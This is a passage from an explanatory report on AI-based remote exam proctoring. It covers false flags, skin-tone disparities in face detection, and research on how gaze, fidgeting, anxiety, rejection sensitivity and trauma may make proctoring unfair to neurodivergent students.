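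If an instructor never reviews a flag, it does little harm to an honest student as long as the instructor ignores the score as well. The danger is that an instructor who doesn't have time to watch the video will still treat a high score as evidence. Nobody seems to have counted how often this happens.

Students can be told about a flag even when a reviewer dismisses it. The University of Iowa gives instructors a sample message for students whose recording had a high suspicion level because of sound in the room. In it, the instructor says they don't suspect misconduct and reminds the student to choose a quiet, private and well-lit place next time. This is useful advice for a student with noisy neighbours, but one who was humming to concentrate could easily take it as a request to stop.

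### Why ProctorU stopped selling AI-only proctoring

In May 2021, ProctorU (2021), one of the largest proctoring companies, announced that it would stop selling services in which software flagged recordings and customers were responsible for reviewing them. From then on, one of its own trained proctors would watch or review every session. It gave three reasons: customers weren't reviewing the flags, the software created more chances to implicate students unfairly, and the review work fell on already overloaded instructors.

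ProctorU's data showed that schools and testing bodies reviewed only about 11% of the sessions its software had flagged. The company also estimated that an instructor with 150 students would need nine hours to review a single one-hour exam. That is less than four minutes per recording, so the estimate assumes that the instructor skips most of the video. The company said a trained person would dismiss some flags, such as those for a student repeatedly rubbing their eyes or a dog barking. Its chief executive, Scott McFarland, wrote in Times Higher Education that instructors had 85% fewer flagged incidents to review when a proctor was involved.

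ProctorU had a commercial reason to make this argument. In its written response to US senators, ProctorU said that nearly 95% of the exams it handled already had live proctors, so it was giving up a small part of its business while criticising its competitors' main product. The 85% figure shows that proctors dismissed or prevented most incidents, but not whether they were right to. Still, the company published figures that made one of its own products look bad, and the Iowa audit found something similar.

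Proctorio, which sells automated proctoring, disagreed. Its spokesperson told Young (2021), in *Amid Objections to Automated Proctoring, One Company Abandons the Practice*, that live human proctors invade privacy more, are inconsistent and create uncomfortable situations for test-takers. Both companies may be right, since a human proctor can recognise a harmless movement but can also make a student more uncomfortable by watching them.

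Other companies continued to sell proctoring without human review. Wichita State University's *WSU replacing ProctorU with Examity* announced that the university would change suppliers for spring 2022 to lower students' costs. Examity's cheapest option, at $3.75 a test, recorded students and used AI to flag irregularities "without a proctor audit".

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, welcomed ProctorU's decision but warned that institutions might trust a vendor's human reviewers too much. EFF wants every company to publish how many videos people review and how many flags they dismiss at each stage. With these figures, outsiders could at least repeat the California calculation for ordinary university exams.

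### Detection and deterrence

Software that rarely detects cheating could still deter students who believe it works. Most of the Twente volunteers thought that Proctorio would prevent cheating, although it missed every cheater in the experiment. Bergmans and colleagues likened online proctoring to a placebo. They also noted that it stops some obvious cheating, such as sitting together and sharing answers, which nobody in their experiment tried.

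Most of the evidence for deterrence comes from exam scores. In one study of 648 students, average scores in two online courses were 10 to 20 percentage points lower after the university introduced webcam proctoring. The courses otherwise stayed much the same, but the researchers compared different students in different years. *Effects of Proctoring on Online Intelligence Measurement* reports on a meta-analysis that pooled 49 studies of ability tests. People scored an average of 0.20 standard deviations higher without proctoring, which is a small difference, and some of the tests were taken on paper.

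Randomised experiments are better evidence, because chance decides who is proctored. Karim and colleagues randomly assigned people to take ability tests with or without remote proctoring. Bergmans and colleagues report that the unproctored group scored higher, but 30% of the proctored group withdrew, compared with 19% of the others. The scores are harder to compare if the people who withdrew were different from those who stayed. In *Utilizing webcam-based proctoring to deter misconduct in online exams*, Hylton, Levy and Dringus (2016) gave two groups in the same course the same online exams and proctored only one of them. The groups' scores did not differ significantly, but the proctored group finished significantly faster. Those students may have spent less time looking up answers, or they may have rushed to get away from the camera.

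Anxiety can also lower scores, so a study that measures cheating directly is more informative. Researchers led from OISE, the University of Toronto's education institute, ran four randomised field studies with more than 700 second-year students and measured whether they cheated in real exams. The students cheated less when the researchers trusted them to take the exam unsupervised. This undermines the assumption that watching students always makes them more honest, though the studies tested supervision in general and don't show what a webcam would do.

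Any deterrent effect also depends on students still believing that somebody will watch the recordings. McFarland argued that students soon realize a teacher who returns marks the next morning can't have watched all the videos. The students who keep worrying about the camera may be the anxious ones who never intended to cheat.

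## Are disabled students and students of colour flagged more often?

Students with darker skin received several times as many flags as their classmates in the most detailed study so far. There is no comparable study of disabled students. Psychologists have measured some of the behaviour that proctoring software treats as suspicious, such as looking away and fidgeting. Their results give some reason to expect more flags for some neurodivergent students, but contradict a common assumption about autistic people.

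### Skin tone and flags at Louisville

*Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* covered 357 students in four large science and technology courses at the University of Louisville in autumn 2020. The researchers collected Respondus Monitor's results from one exam in each course. They classified students' skin tone by comparing the photo from the start of each exam with a six-step colour scale. A second researcher rated 40 of the photos, and the two ratings matched exactly on only 47% but were within one step on 97.5%, so the researchers merged the six steps into three groups.

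| Average per student | Darker skin (41 students) | Medium skin (187) | Lighter skin (129) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags per exam | 6.07 | 1.91 | 1.19 |
| "Missing from frame" flags per exam | 4.79 | 1.39 | 0.83 |
| Share of exam time flagged | 7.64% | 3.33% | 1.56% |
| Share of exam time with face detected | 78% | 87% | 92% |

In a one-hour exam, these shares come to about four and a half minutes of flagged time for a student with darker skin and less than one minute for a student with lighter skin. "Missing from frame" flags make up about four-fifths of the gap in flags between the two groups. This suggests that the main problem was the software failing to detect the faces of darker-skinned students who were still sitting in front of the camera.

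The differences were significant in tests that compare ranks instead of averages. These tests are less sensitive to extreme cases, such as a few students with dozens of flags, who can pull up an average, especially in a group of 41. Results by self-reported race were similar. Respondus flagged Black students for an average of 2.80 minutes and White students for 0.85 minutes. No other pair of racial groups differed significantly in the number of flags.

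Men and women received similar numbers of flags overall, but women with the darkest skin were the most likely to be flagged. The software was 4.36 times more likely to flag them than women with medium skin and 5.6 times more likely than women with lighter skin. It was also more likely to flag them than men with darker skin, but the darkest group included only 24 women and 17 men, so the size of that difference is uncertain. Women with the darkest skin also had more flags for internet interruptions than any other group, which may explain a small part of the result.

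### Did the flagged students behave differently?

To check whether the software flagged darker-skinned students more often because more of them cheated, the researchers watched the 298 videos that were still available. They looked for signs such as a second screen, repeated glances off camera or talking to somebody about the exam, and found possible cheating in 12 videos. None of the 12 students was Black, and nine were White.

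Twelve suspected cheaters are too few to compare cheating rates between groups. The reviewers could also see each student's skin colour, and they counted a video as honest whenever they were unsure. Still, they found nothing to suggest that cheating explained the gap. Respondus had given eight of the 12 a low priority for review, so an instructor who relied on the ranking would probably have missed most of them.

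The researchers also checked whether behaviour, noise or lighting could explain the difference in flags. Many students leaned their heads on their hands, wiped their faces or moved so close to the screen that the camera lost their chin and mouth, but this was about equally common across skin tones, as was background noise. Students with darker or medium skin were slightly more likely to have a lamp or window behind or beside them, which can make a face harder to detect. But across all students, the direction of the light had no clear relationship with flags.

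Proctoring companies recommend extra lighting for students with darker skin. The researchers accept that this may help detection, but object that it shows students the software treats them differently because of their skin. Asking instructors to check these students' videos more carefully has a similar drawback, since staff then watch them more closely than their classmates.

This is good evidence of a gap in one product on one campus in 2020. Respondus may have improved its face detection since then. Some students with slow internet connections had no video, so the study left them out. It also did not measure what instructors did with the flags. According to the university's records, Respondus was never the main evidence in a reported cheating case and served as supporting evidence in only three. But some instructors told the researchers that they often used the software to identify cheating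 and rarely reported the cases, so the official count may miss most of its influence.

### Face recognition in law exams

Software can also fail to recognise a student whose face it has detected. *Watching the watchers* (Burgess, Ginsberg and colleagues, 2022) tested the face recognition model used by Examplify, an exam program common in US law schools. Before the exam, Examplify compares the student's face with an earlier photo, and it repeats the check at intervals during the exam if the school chooses. A failed comparison can keep a student out of the exam or send the recording to a person for review.

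The researchers used three public photo collections to measure how often the model failed to match two photos of the same person. In MORPH-II, where conditions were fairly controlled, it failed for 0.57% of comparisons of Black people and 1.1% of comparisons of White people. In the two collections with more varied photos, the rates were 23% for Black people and 22% for White people in LFWA+, and 20% and 13% in VGGFace2.

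Only the last collection shows a large disadvantage for Black people. Four of the five recognition models tested on VGGFace2 failed more often for Black people than for White people, so the problem was not specific to Examplify. But the difference between collections was much larger than the difference between races, so the result for a real student may depend heavily on photo quality and room lighting. None of the collections came from exam webcams, and the researchers compared racial labels because the collections did not record skin tone.

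### What companies have tested

Nobody seems to have repeated the Louisville study with a newer version of Respondus, or published a similar one for another major product. Proctorio has commissioned outside audits of its AI since 2019. In *Setting the Record Straight*, the company says its auditors "found no measurable bias" in its face detection, and it offers the reports to current and prospective partners. A university can therefore ask for the evidence before it buys the software, but a student who has been asked to shine a lamp on their face would probably find it harder to get.

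In the same post, Proctorio objects that a well-known test used FairFace, a public collection of faces that includes children, cartoon images and partial side views, and no webcam pictures. This is a reasonable criticism, though students do turn sideways during exams. A published test on webcam images of adults with different skin tones, lighting and head positions would answer it. The EDU Ledger reported that Proctorio had told US senators it was working with BABL AI, an AI ethics consultancy, on face detection and starting an independent study of possible bias. In *Response to RTL Nieuws*, written after a Dutch student's discrimination complaint, Proctorio accepts that face detection depends on lighting.

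Belzak's 2025 analysis of human proctors, published by Duolingo, found signs of bias by nationality but no effect of gender or age. Decisions that used AI signals may have been less biased in favour of the proctor's own nationality than decisions based on human judgement alone, although the researchers want more evidence on this.

Belzak and colleagues report that, after receiving stricter instructions, proctors in the company's experiments rejected 87% of fake copy-typing alerts for American, Canadian and French test-takers, 71% for Chinese test-takers and 58% for Indian test-takers. The gap between the first group and Chinese test-takers, previously 50 percentage points, was no longer statistically significant. The gap between the first group and Indian test-takers, which had not quite reached significance before the change, was now significant. Each group had between 17 and 30 people,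 so the percentages are rough. About 70% of the proctors came from the Americas or Europe, which may partly explain the gaps.

These experiments suggest that replacing software with people would not remove unequal treatment. They also show that a company can measure unequal treatment when it knows who the test-takers are. Duolingo's two studies did not examine disability.

### Looking away to think

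The experiments suggest that almost everyone looks away while thinking, though people often assume that autistic students will receive more gaze flags because they avoid eye contact.

In *Gaze aversion as a cognitive load management strategy in autism spectrum disorder*, Doherty-Sneddon, Riby and Whittle (2011) asked 20 autistic pupils aged 11 to 17 mental arithmetic questions. They compared these pupils with 20 non-autistic children, who were younger on average but had similar vocabulary scores. An experimenter sat across the table and kept looking at the child while a video camera recorded where the child looked. Each child's teacher adjusted the questions so that some were easy for that child and others very hard.

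While thinking, the autistic pupils looked away from the experimenter 74% of the time, compared with 83% for the other children. Both groups looked away more as the questions became harder, and the autistic pupils went from 62% on easy questions to 82% on hard ones. The autistic pupils looked away more than the other children while listening to a question, 37% of the time against 23%. *Face-to-face interference in typical and atypical development* found the same pattern in a different group of autistic people.

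The study doesn't support the idea that autistic students look away more than others when working something out. A difference in gaze could matter more under live proctoring, if a proctor interrupts with a spoken instruction and expects the student to look at the camera. Both possibilities need testing in real exams, because looking away from a person's face is different from looking away from a screen. The sample was small, and 19 of the 20 autistic pupils were boys.

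Adults look away from a screen too. Abeles, Amit and Yuval-Greenberg (2018), in *Oculomotor behavior during non-visual tasks*, showed 20 adults pictures on a monitor. The adults had to remember the pictures in one task, and in the other they ignored them and kept adding or subtracting 7 in their heads. The eye tracker recorded their gaze as away from the picture 9.9% of the time during the arithmetic and 1.6% of the time while they studied it.

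The researchers put a white cardboard tunnel around the edge of the screen to discourage looking away, and participants had their heads on a rest. People at home, without these restrictions, might look away more. But the 9.9% includes moments when people closed their eyes or looked at an empty part of the monitor, and the figure varied a lot between people. Students also have more reason to look back at an exam question than at an irrelevant picture.

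Looking away may help people concentrate. Doherty-Sneddon and colleagues cite earlier work in which training children to look away more while thinking improved their performance. They advise adults not to demand eye contact from a child working on a problem. A gaze detector with a fixed limit could therefore flag honest students most often on the hardest questions, when they have the best reason to look away.

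ADHD may add to this. Elbaum, Braw and colleagues (2020), in *Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder (ADHD)*, compared 43 undergraduates with ADHD and 42 without on a 19-minute attention test. The students pressed a key whenever a particular card appeared in the middle of the screen and tried to ignore distractions such as a cartoon dog and barking. Those with ADHD spent significantly more time looking at areas irrelevant to the task, and the groups were easiest to tell apart when the distractions were visual.

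The study counted looks at other parts of the screen together with looks away from it. Proctoring software might not flag a student distracted by the on-screen cartoon dog, because the student would still be facing the monitor. The experiment gives a reason to expect more gaze flags for students with ADHD, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how many more.

At a conference in 2025, Duolingo researchers acknowledged that gaze may vary widely between cultures and "neurotypes". Duolingo (2025) says it designs its systems to allow for unusual gaze that isn't suspicious, but it gave no figures for how often they flag neurodivergent test-takers.

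### Moving to pay attention

Researchers have repeatedly measured extra movement in people with ADHD. *Using Wearables in Mental Health Care for Children and Adolescents*, a 2026 review, found eight studies that used sensors to measure young people's movement, five of them about ADHD. In one, a group of 49 children with ADHD moved more than a group of 14 without it. Hyperactivity usually decreases with age but may persist into university. *Diurnal variation of motor activity in adult ADHD patients* cites an infrared tracking study in which movement distinguished adults with ADHD better than inattention or impulsivity did.

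Some of this movement may be useful. In *A quantitative analysis of fidgeting in ADHD and its relation to performance*, Son, Calub and colleagues (2024) put movement sensors on the left wrist and right ankle of 70 adults with ADHD. They then did 120 rounds of a task that required reporting the direction of an arrow while ignoring the arrows on either side. Participants fidgeted more in rounds they got right than in rounds they got wrong. Those with steadier reaction times also fidgeted more towards the end, when it was presumably harder to stay alert.

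The researchers think fidgeting may help people with ADHD sustain attention, but the study can't establish this because it had no comparison group and recruited only people who reported fidgeting often. People may simply fidget more when they are engaged. *Hyperactivity in ADHD* is closer to a direct test because the researchers controlled when children could move. Children took a test of how well they could suppress an automatic response, once while pedalling under a desk and once while sitting still. Those with ADHD responded faster when they could pedal, while those without ADHD did about equally well either way.

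These findings suggest that telling a student with ADHD to keep still could make the exam harder for them, but they are weaker evidence about flags. A foot tapping under the desk is out of a laptop camera's view, and a wrist may be too. Proctorio's metric for head and eye movement would register fidgeting only when it moves the student's head. A student who bounces a knee may therefore have no problem with the software, while one who rocks back and forth could trigger it throughout the exam.

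### Tics, reading aloud and getting close to the screen

There is less research on other behaviour that proctoring software might misread. Tics are sudden movements or sounds that a person can't fully control, such as head jerks, grimaces and throat clearing. A head jerk resembles a quick glance to the side, and a vocal tic could raise the measured sound level. Healthy Debate (2021) describes the concern about involuntary movements and adds that some students need to check their phones for medical reasons, which the software may also treat as suspicious. The article is journalism about a plausible problem and does not show how often it happens.

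Some students, such as those with dyslexia, read aloud because hearing the words helps them follow a text. Software that identifies the speaker could distinguish the student's voice from someone else's, which a measure of sound level cannot do. A reviewer would still have to listen to the words in the clip to know whether the student was reading the question or asking for help.

Students with low vision may lean in so close that part of their face leaves the camera's view, much as some of the Louisville students did. Others use a screen magnifier, which enlarges a small part of the page at a time, so they have to move around the page more to read the same question. Proctorio can flag a student who scrolls much more than the class average, so using a magnifier could plausibly get a student flagged unless the instructor has turned that flag off.

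The clearest documented case of a disability itself causing a flag involves the room scan. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Honorlock* support page explains that a student with a motor disability may be unable to pick up the computer and film the room. Honorlock still lets the student take the exam, but the quality of the scan creates a flag for the instructor to review.

Ohio State University warns its instructors that Honorlock may flag behaviour that matches a student's approved accommodations. It tells them to watch the entire video before deciding whether the student broke a rule. If a setting conflicts with an accommodation, they are to use another form of proctoring, which may mean the student takes the exam without Honorlock. According to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Honorlock Accessibility and Usability Information (Student)*, most disabled students can get through the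 process with enough guidance and planning. But when the university evaluated the software, it found accessibility barriers, particularly for students with visual disabilities.

### Nobody has published flag rates by diagnosis

No published study appears to have compared how often proctoring software flags students with and without a diagnosis such as autism, ADHD or Tourette syndrome. Kwapisz and colleagues write that proctoring technologies have been shown to flag disabled students unfairly. Their own interviews with sixteen students provide valuable testimony about false suspicion, but the sample is too small to establish a flag rate. The experiments on gaze and movement measured behaviour, so any conclusion about flags is an inference.

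Proctorio denies discriminating against neurodivergent test-takers. It cites Rom Delacroix, a nursing instructor at the University of Tampa, who noticed that his students with ADHD scored better and could focus in a place of their choice. He could well be right, as some students with ADHD may work better at home than in a crowded exam hall. But they could still receive extra flags, and one instructor's observations about scores don't show how often that happens.

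A proper study would have to link flags to disability records. Proctoring companies have the flags, and university disability offices have the records and good reasons to keep them confidential. Many neurodivergent students have never registered with the office, so researchers would also need to ask students directly. Reviewers who don't know the diagnoses would then have to check the recordings for cheating, since the aim is to compare how often honest students are flagged.

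The study would also need to be fairly large. If the true false-flag rate were 10% for most students and 20% for students with ADHD, a researcher would need about 200 honest students in each group to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the conventional 5% threshold. One university could probably manage this over several large courses. The Twente experiment had only five students acting nervous, which is far too few.

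### What a doubled false-flag rate would do

In the earlier example, 10 of 200 students cheat, and a false-flag rate of 10% leads to 19 false flags. If the software catches only 5 of the cheats, about 21% of the flagged students cheated. If the false-flag rate doubled to 20% for everyone, the software would flag 38 honest students and the same 5 cheats, so only about 12% of the flagged students would have cheated.

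In a real class, a higher rate would probably affect only some students. If 20 of the 190 honest students are neurodivergent and have a false-flag rate of 20%, while the other 170 have a rate of 10%, the software flags 4 of the neurodivergent students and 17 of the others. That makes 21 in total, compared with 19 if everyone had a rate of 10%. An instructor would hardly notice the difference, and a university that checks only the overall number of flags could miss the problem.

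Over 20 exams, each neurodivergent student would be falsely flagged in four on average, compared with two for their classmates. If neurodivergent students cheat as often as everyone else, a flag would also be weaker evidence against them, so an instructor who treats all flags alike will wrongly suspect them more often, even without prejudice.

The actual ratio could be higher or lower than two, and it probably varies between conditions and products. Flag rates could also vary a lot among students with the same diagnosis. Most autistic students might never receive a flag for movement, while a few who rock visibly receive one in every exam. An average for the whole group would hide how badly the software worked for those few.

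### Learning each student's habits

One possible solution is to compare each student's behaviour with their own behaviour in a mock exam, as the undergraduate thesis *Adaptive AI Algorithms for Proctoring* (Wegiriya, 2025) proposes. Its prototype records the mock exam and trains a small neural network, called an autoencoder, to compress and reconstruct the images of that student. The network reconstructs familiar behaviour well and unfamiliar behaviour badly. During the real exam, the software still uses fixed rules to detect behaviour such as turning away or whispering, but it can suppress the alert if the network reconstructs that behaviour well.

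In a first test, ten people repeated gestures such as scratching their head or adjusting their glasses in a mock exam of two to three minutes, then made the same gestures in a simulated real exam. The software recognised 94.1% of the familiar behaviour when the room and clothing stayed the same. This fell to 82.7% with a different background or lighting, and to 76.5% when the person also changed their appearance, for example by taking off their glasses.

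Wegiriya then tested the whole system on 20 student volunteers, who acted out some suspicious behaviour on request. The system raised false alerts for 22 of 175 innocent events, or about 13%. In a separate test with five students and no individual profiles, it raised false alerts for 18 of 37 innocent events, or about 49%. It caught 85% of suspicious events with profiles and 83% without.

This result is promising, but it comes from a small test of a prototype. The two groups were different sizes, and the volunteers knew what behaviour the system was designed to detect. The figures count events instead of students, so one person who fidgeted often could have a large effect on them. The thesis does not report results for neurodivergent students, who would be the most important to test.

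Keeping the same room, lighting and clothes for both exams could also be hard for students who share a home or live elsewhere during the holidays. Some behaviour changes even when the setting stays the same. Tics, for instance, can come and go over weeks, so a mock exam in September may not include the tics a student has in December.

A student could also cheat by looking down at an empty spot on the desk throughout the mock exam and putting notes there for the real one, because the software would have learned that looking down is normal for that student. One of the eight people who gave early feedback on the prototype worried that it would miss subtle cheating. Universities could reduce the risk by having a person watch the mock exam, but that person would have to decide which of the student's habits to accept, a judgement similar to the one the software was supposed to make easier.

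## Why might being watched be harder for autistic, rejection-sensitive and anxious students?

A camera may trouble some students more than others because they worry that someone will misread their behaviour, and worry takes up mental capacity they need for the questions. Students who expect rejection, hide autistic or ADHD behaviour, or have lived through trauma may worry more than their classmates. Researchers have studied each part of this explanation, but almost always in laboratories or everyday life, so applying their results to proctored exams is mostly inference.

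### How worry uses up working memory

Working memory is the small amount of information a person can hold and use at once. To work out 18% of 350 in their head, a student might find 20% (70), remember it while finding 2% (7), and then subtract to get 63. If a worry pushes out the 70, the student has to start again.

*Effect of remote online exam delivery on student experience and performance* (Jaap, Dewar and colleagues, 2021) applies attentional control theory to test anxiety among medical students at Edinburgh. According to the theory, people have one attention system that follows their goals and another that responds to whatever stands out, and anxiety strengthens the second at the expense of the first. An anxious student therefore finds it harder to ignore a noise, a message on the screen or a thought about failing. People can often compensate by trying harder or taking longer, so the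 first effect of anxiety may be to slow them down, which matters in an exam with a strict time limit.

Some proctoring products add conspicuous elements to the exam screen. *Under Observation*, Loveless's philosophical chapter on remote proctoring, describes a Rutgers University student who saw a red warning band and a small live picture of herself on the screen while she worked.

Experiments on being observed modestly support the theory. In *Social Facilitation*, Bond and Titus (1983) pooled 241 studies and found that other people's presence made participants faster at simple tasks but slower and less accurate at complex ones. The effects were small, accounting for 0.3% to 3% of the variation in a typical experiment, and had little to do with how much people feared being judged.

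Being judged seems to strengthen the body's stress response. *Acute Stressors and Cortisol Responses* (Dickerson and Kemeny, 2004) reviewed 208 laboratory studies of cortisol, a hormone the body releases under stress. Cortisol rose most, and took longest to return to normal, when participants could be judged badly by others and could not control the outcome. A proctored exam may have both features for a student who can't predict what the software will flag. But every exam involves judgement, so these studies don't show how much stress the camera adds.

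Feeling anxious doesn't always lead to a worse result either. The Edinburgh students sat their exams at home in 2020 without proctoring, and some felt calmer than usual while others felt more anxious. Jaap and colleagues saw no obvious sign that anyone did better or worse than their earlier results predicted. But the students could look things up, which may have made up for some of the strain on working memory.

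### Expecting rejection

Rejection sensitivity is a concept from research on close relationships. In *Implications of Rejection Sensitivity for Intimate Relationships*, Downey and Feldman (1996) define rejection-sensitive people as those who anxiously expect rejection, readily see it and overreact to it. They propose that children whose parents often meet their needs with rejection learn to expect rejection from other people who matter to them, and that as adults they watch for signs of it, find it in ambiguous behaviour, and respond with anger, despair or withdrawal.

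The researchers measured the first part by giving 584 undergraduates a questionnaire about 18 situations, such as asking a professor for extra help. For each one, the students rated from 1 to 6 how anxious they would be about the answer and how likely they thought the other person was to say yes.

score for one situation = anxiety × (7 − expected acceptance)

A student who is very anxious (6) but confident that the professor will help (6) scores 6 × 1 = 6. An equally anxious student who expects a refusal (1) scores 6 × 6 = 36. A student's final score is the average over all 18 situations, and the group's mean was 9.66. Similarly, two students may care equally about being accused of cheating while only one expects it.

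Downey and Feldman then found that people with high scores were more likely than others to see deliberate rejection when someone they had just had a friendly conversation with behaved ambiguously.

Rejection sensitivity and anxiety often occur together. *Associations between rejection sensitivity and mental health outcomes* (2017), a meta-analysis of 75 studies, found that rejection sensitivity had a correlation of 0.41 with anxiety and 0.33 with depression. These correlations are moderate, and they don't show whether expecting rejection makes people anxious or the reverse.

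An experiment with university students came closer to a proctored exam, because the supposed judges were strangers whom the participants never met. Gurbuz, Riby and colleagues (2024), in *Associations between autistic traits, depression, social anxiety and social rejection*, asked 20 autistic and 40 non-autistic students to send in a photo and told them, falsely, that strangers would judge it. The students then looked at pictures of the strangers and guessed whether each one had liked them.

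Autistic students predicted that they were liked 44% of the time, compared with 51% for the others. The difference only just reached statistical significance, and neither group's guesses differed reliably from an even split. When autistic traits, depression and social anxiety were considered together, only social anxiety predicted who expected rejection. Autistic traits and social anxiety were strongly correlated (0.76), so a sample of this size can't separate the two very well. Still, the result suggests that social anxiety might be a better predictor than an autism diagnosis of which students will find a proctor hardest to bear.

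### Rejection sensitive dysphoria, a popular but disputed term

Many neurodivergent people use a stronger term, rejection sensitive dysphoria (RSD), for intense pain at real or perceived rejection. The psychiatrist William Dodson did most to popularise it. *What is rejection sensitive dysphoria?*, from the American ADHD charity CHADD, quotes his description of a "triggered, wordless emotional pain" that follows a loss of approval, love or respect. According to WHYY's *What is rejection sensitive dysphoria*, Dodson found the idea in the notes of Paul Wender, an early ADHD researcher, and began asking his own patients about it. Virtually all of them said it was a very big problem. He and his colleagues wrote a paper on RSD, but he gave up after it was repeatedly rejected over ten years.

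*What Is… Rejection Sensitive Dysphoria* (Mental Health at Home, 2022) traces the phrase "rejection sensitive dysphoria" (RSD) to a 1982 paper on a form of depression, and finds plenty of research on rejection sensitivity but little on RSD. Patients' answers to a direct question from their own psychiatrist are also weak evidence of how common an experience is. RSD is not a diagnosis, and *What is Rejection Sensitivity Dysphoria (RSD)?* (Hinze, Attwood and Garnett, 2026) points out that autism research has not established it as a distinct condition.

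The most thorough review of the evidence on autism is *Rejection Sensitivity Dysphoria in Autistic Adults* (van Asselt, Reekers and Roke, 2026). The reviewers searched for research on how autistic adults, and adults with many autistic traits, respond to rejection and criticism, and included 12 studies: six experiments, four qualitative studies and two surveys. Some studies found stronger reactions in autistic people, while others found weaker reactions or no clear difference. Autistic people who described rejection in their own words consistently found it very distressing. None of the 12 studies examined responses to criticism, although an accusation of cheating is more like criticism than like exclusion from a group.

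In interviews published in 2025, 19 autistic adults described overwhelming and exhausting feelings when they expected or perceived rejection or criticism. Van Asselt's thesis, *Managing Stress and Social Pain in Autistic Individuals* (2026), includes the study. Simply Psychology's *How Autistic People Describe The Pain Behind Rejection* reports that even a small or neutral cue could set these feelings off. When someone looked away during a conversation, one woman immediately concluded that she was taking too long and that the other person didn't like her. Another participant had avoided the dentist for ten years after being scolded for missing appointments.

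These people volunteered to talk about rejection, so their accounts show how bad it can be but not how often it happens. Van Asselt's larger survey compared 1,425 autistic adults with 187 non-autistic adults and found that the autistic group reported only slightly more sensitivity to social pain. Within the autistic group, people with lower self-esteem reported greater sensitivity.

Whether RSD comes from the brain or from experience matters for exam design, because a university can change a student's surroundings but not their temperament. Sandland (2025), a neurodivergent researcher, interviewed seven other neurodivergent adults about RSD. According to Simply Psychology's *Why Neurodivergent Rejection Feels Like Scar Tissue*, participants traced their reactions to years of bullying and mistreatment, including by teachers, and often felt much better among people who communicated directly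 and honestly. Some disliked the term RSD because "sensitivity" sounded to them like a weakness. Seven interviews can't rule out a biological cause, but they suggest the same person may react very differently in different settings.

### Why an unseen judge fits the pattern

Hinze and colleagues list evaluation, mistakes, delayed replies and unclear facial expressions among the triggers people commonly report. A proctored exam can combine several of these. The student may not know whether anyone is watching, which movements count as suspicious, or whether an instructor's silence afterwards means there is no problem. In an exam hall, a student can at least see the invigilator's face and notice when they look away.

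Waiting to find out whether they have been flagged may be the worst part of proctoring for rejection-sensitive students. In *The lived experience of rejection sensitivity in ADHD*, Rowney-Smith, Sutton and colleagues (2026) held focus groups with five undergraduates who had ADHD. All five agreed that expecting rejection caused more distress than the rejection itself. One had stayed awake until four in the morning checking for a reply to a message. If students react to proctoring in the same way, some could be miserable throughout an exam and for days afterwards without ever being flagged, so more accurate software would only partly help them.

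Fear of criticism also led most of these students to delay assignments or not submit them. A few deliberately handed in poor or late work so they would have an explanation for a disappointing mark. Students with this fear might avoid courses with proctored exams, and a study of exam scores would then not include them.

The comparison is probably not exact, because Downey and Feldman's theory concerns people whose acceptance matters, such as parents, partners, friends and teachers. Software has no opinion of the student, and some students may find it easier to be watched by software than by a human stranger. An email from a lecturer they admire, asking them to explain a flag, could hurt far more than the camera did.

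A student who knows that their tics or rocking could trigger the software can reasonably fear being flagged, and an accusation of cheating can have serious consequences. None of the rejection studies described here took place in a proctored exam, so they can't show how much of a student's fear comes from rejection sensitivity and how much from a realistic view of the risk.

### Masking and the effort of sitting still

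Masking can protect people from rejection, but Hinze and colleagues warn that it may increase exhaustion and self-monitoring, and can lead people to believe that others accept them only when they perform. The students with ADHD in Rowney-Smith and colleagues' focus groups used what one called "a mask of toughness" to hide how much criticism hurt. They said this cut them off from their own feelings and led other people to criticise them more, because they seemed not to mind.

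In a proctored exam, a student who normally rocks while thinking has to notice the urge, hold still, check how they look on camera and then find their place in the question again. Under attentional control theory, each of these steps would compete with the question for working memory. If rocking helps the student concentrate, they lose that help too.

Only some of this has direct support. The experiments described earlier suggest that movement may help people with ADHD concentrate, but they did not test whether suppressing stimming makes it harder for autistic students to solve problems. An experiment could test this fairly easily by giving autistic students two equally difficult sets of questions and telling them to keep still during one. A third set, with a webcam but no instruction about movement, would show whether the camera alone makes students hold still.

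The effect of remote proctoring also depends on what it is compared with. A student who stims freely when alone at home may have to mask once the camera is on, but might mask even more in an exam hall, where classmates can see their whole body. At home, the student can keep a fidget toy or a bouncing foot out of the camera's view.

### Trauma and reminders

Trauma is common among autistic adults, although estimates vary widely. *Research Impacting and Involving Autistic Adults Should Be Trauma Informed* (Steeman, Ancona and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which 72% of participants reported sexual assault, another unwanted sexual experience or physical assault. It also cites estimates that 40% to 60% of autistic adults meet or have met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). PTSD causes lasting symptoms after trauma, such as intrusive memories, constant alertness and avoidance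 of reminders.

The Autism Research Institute's *Sexual victimization in autism* cites a 2020 comparison in which 32% of autistic participants and 4% of non-autistic participants had symptoms of PTSD. Such studies often rely on volunteers, who may have experienced more trauma than autistic people in general, so these percentages should not be taken as the share of autistic students in a class who have PTSD symptoms, though the large gap between the groups is harder to dismiss.

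Some experiences that traumatise autistic people fall outside the standard definitions of trauma. Steeman and colleagues mention bullying and abandonment by a parent. Kerns, Lankenau and colleagues spoke to 14 autistic adults and 15 caregivers for *Exploring Potential Sources of Childhood Trauma* (2022), and concluded that autistic people may find different events traumatic than other people do. A student whose teachers repeatedly punished them for fidgeting might react strongly to a warning about movement, even if nothing in their history would count as trauma on a standard questionnaire.

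Proctoring can remind students of past harm by resembling it. Somebody whose abuser filmed them may panic when software turns on a webcam in their bedroom. A stranger who orders a student to show their room, or takes control of their computer, may remind them of an earlier loss of control. Steeman and colleagues list loss of agency among the parts of police encounters that may harm autistic adults most.

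This account is plausible, but reactions would vary greatly between people. Attwood & Garnett Events' *Understanding Trauma Through Autistic Eyes* explains that trauma triggers are often specific to the original event, so most survivors may not react to a webcam while a few react severely. The guide adds that autistic people may stim more when trauma affects them. A reminder of the trauma during a proctored exam could therefore lead to more movement, more flags and, if a live proctor steps in, another reminder. This sequence is a hypothesis, and the trauma research cited here did not examine exams.

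The same reasoning applies to students without autism. Trauma can affect anyone, and a university can't tell from a list of diagnoses who has lived through it.

### The panopticon and the proctor's gaze

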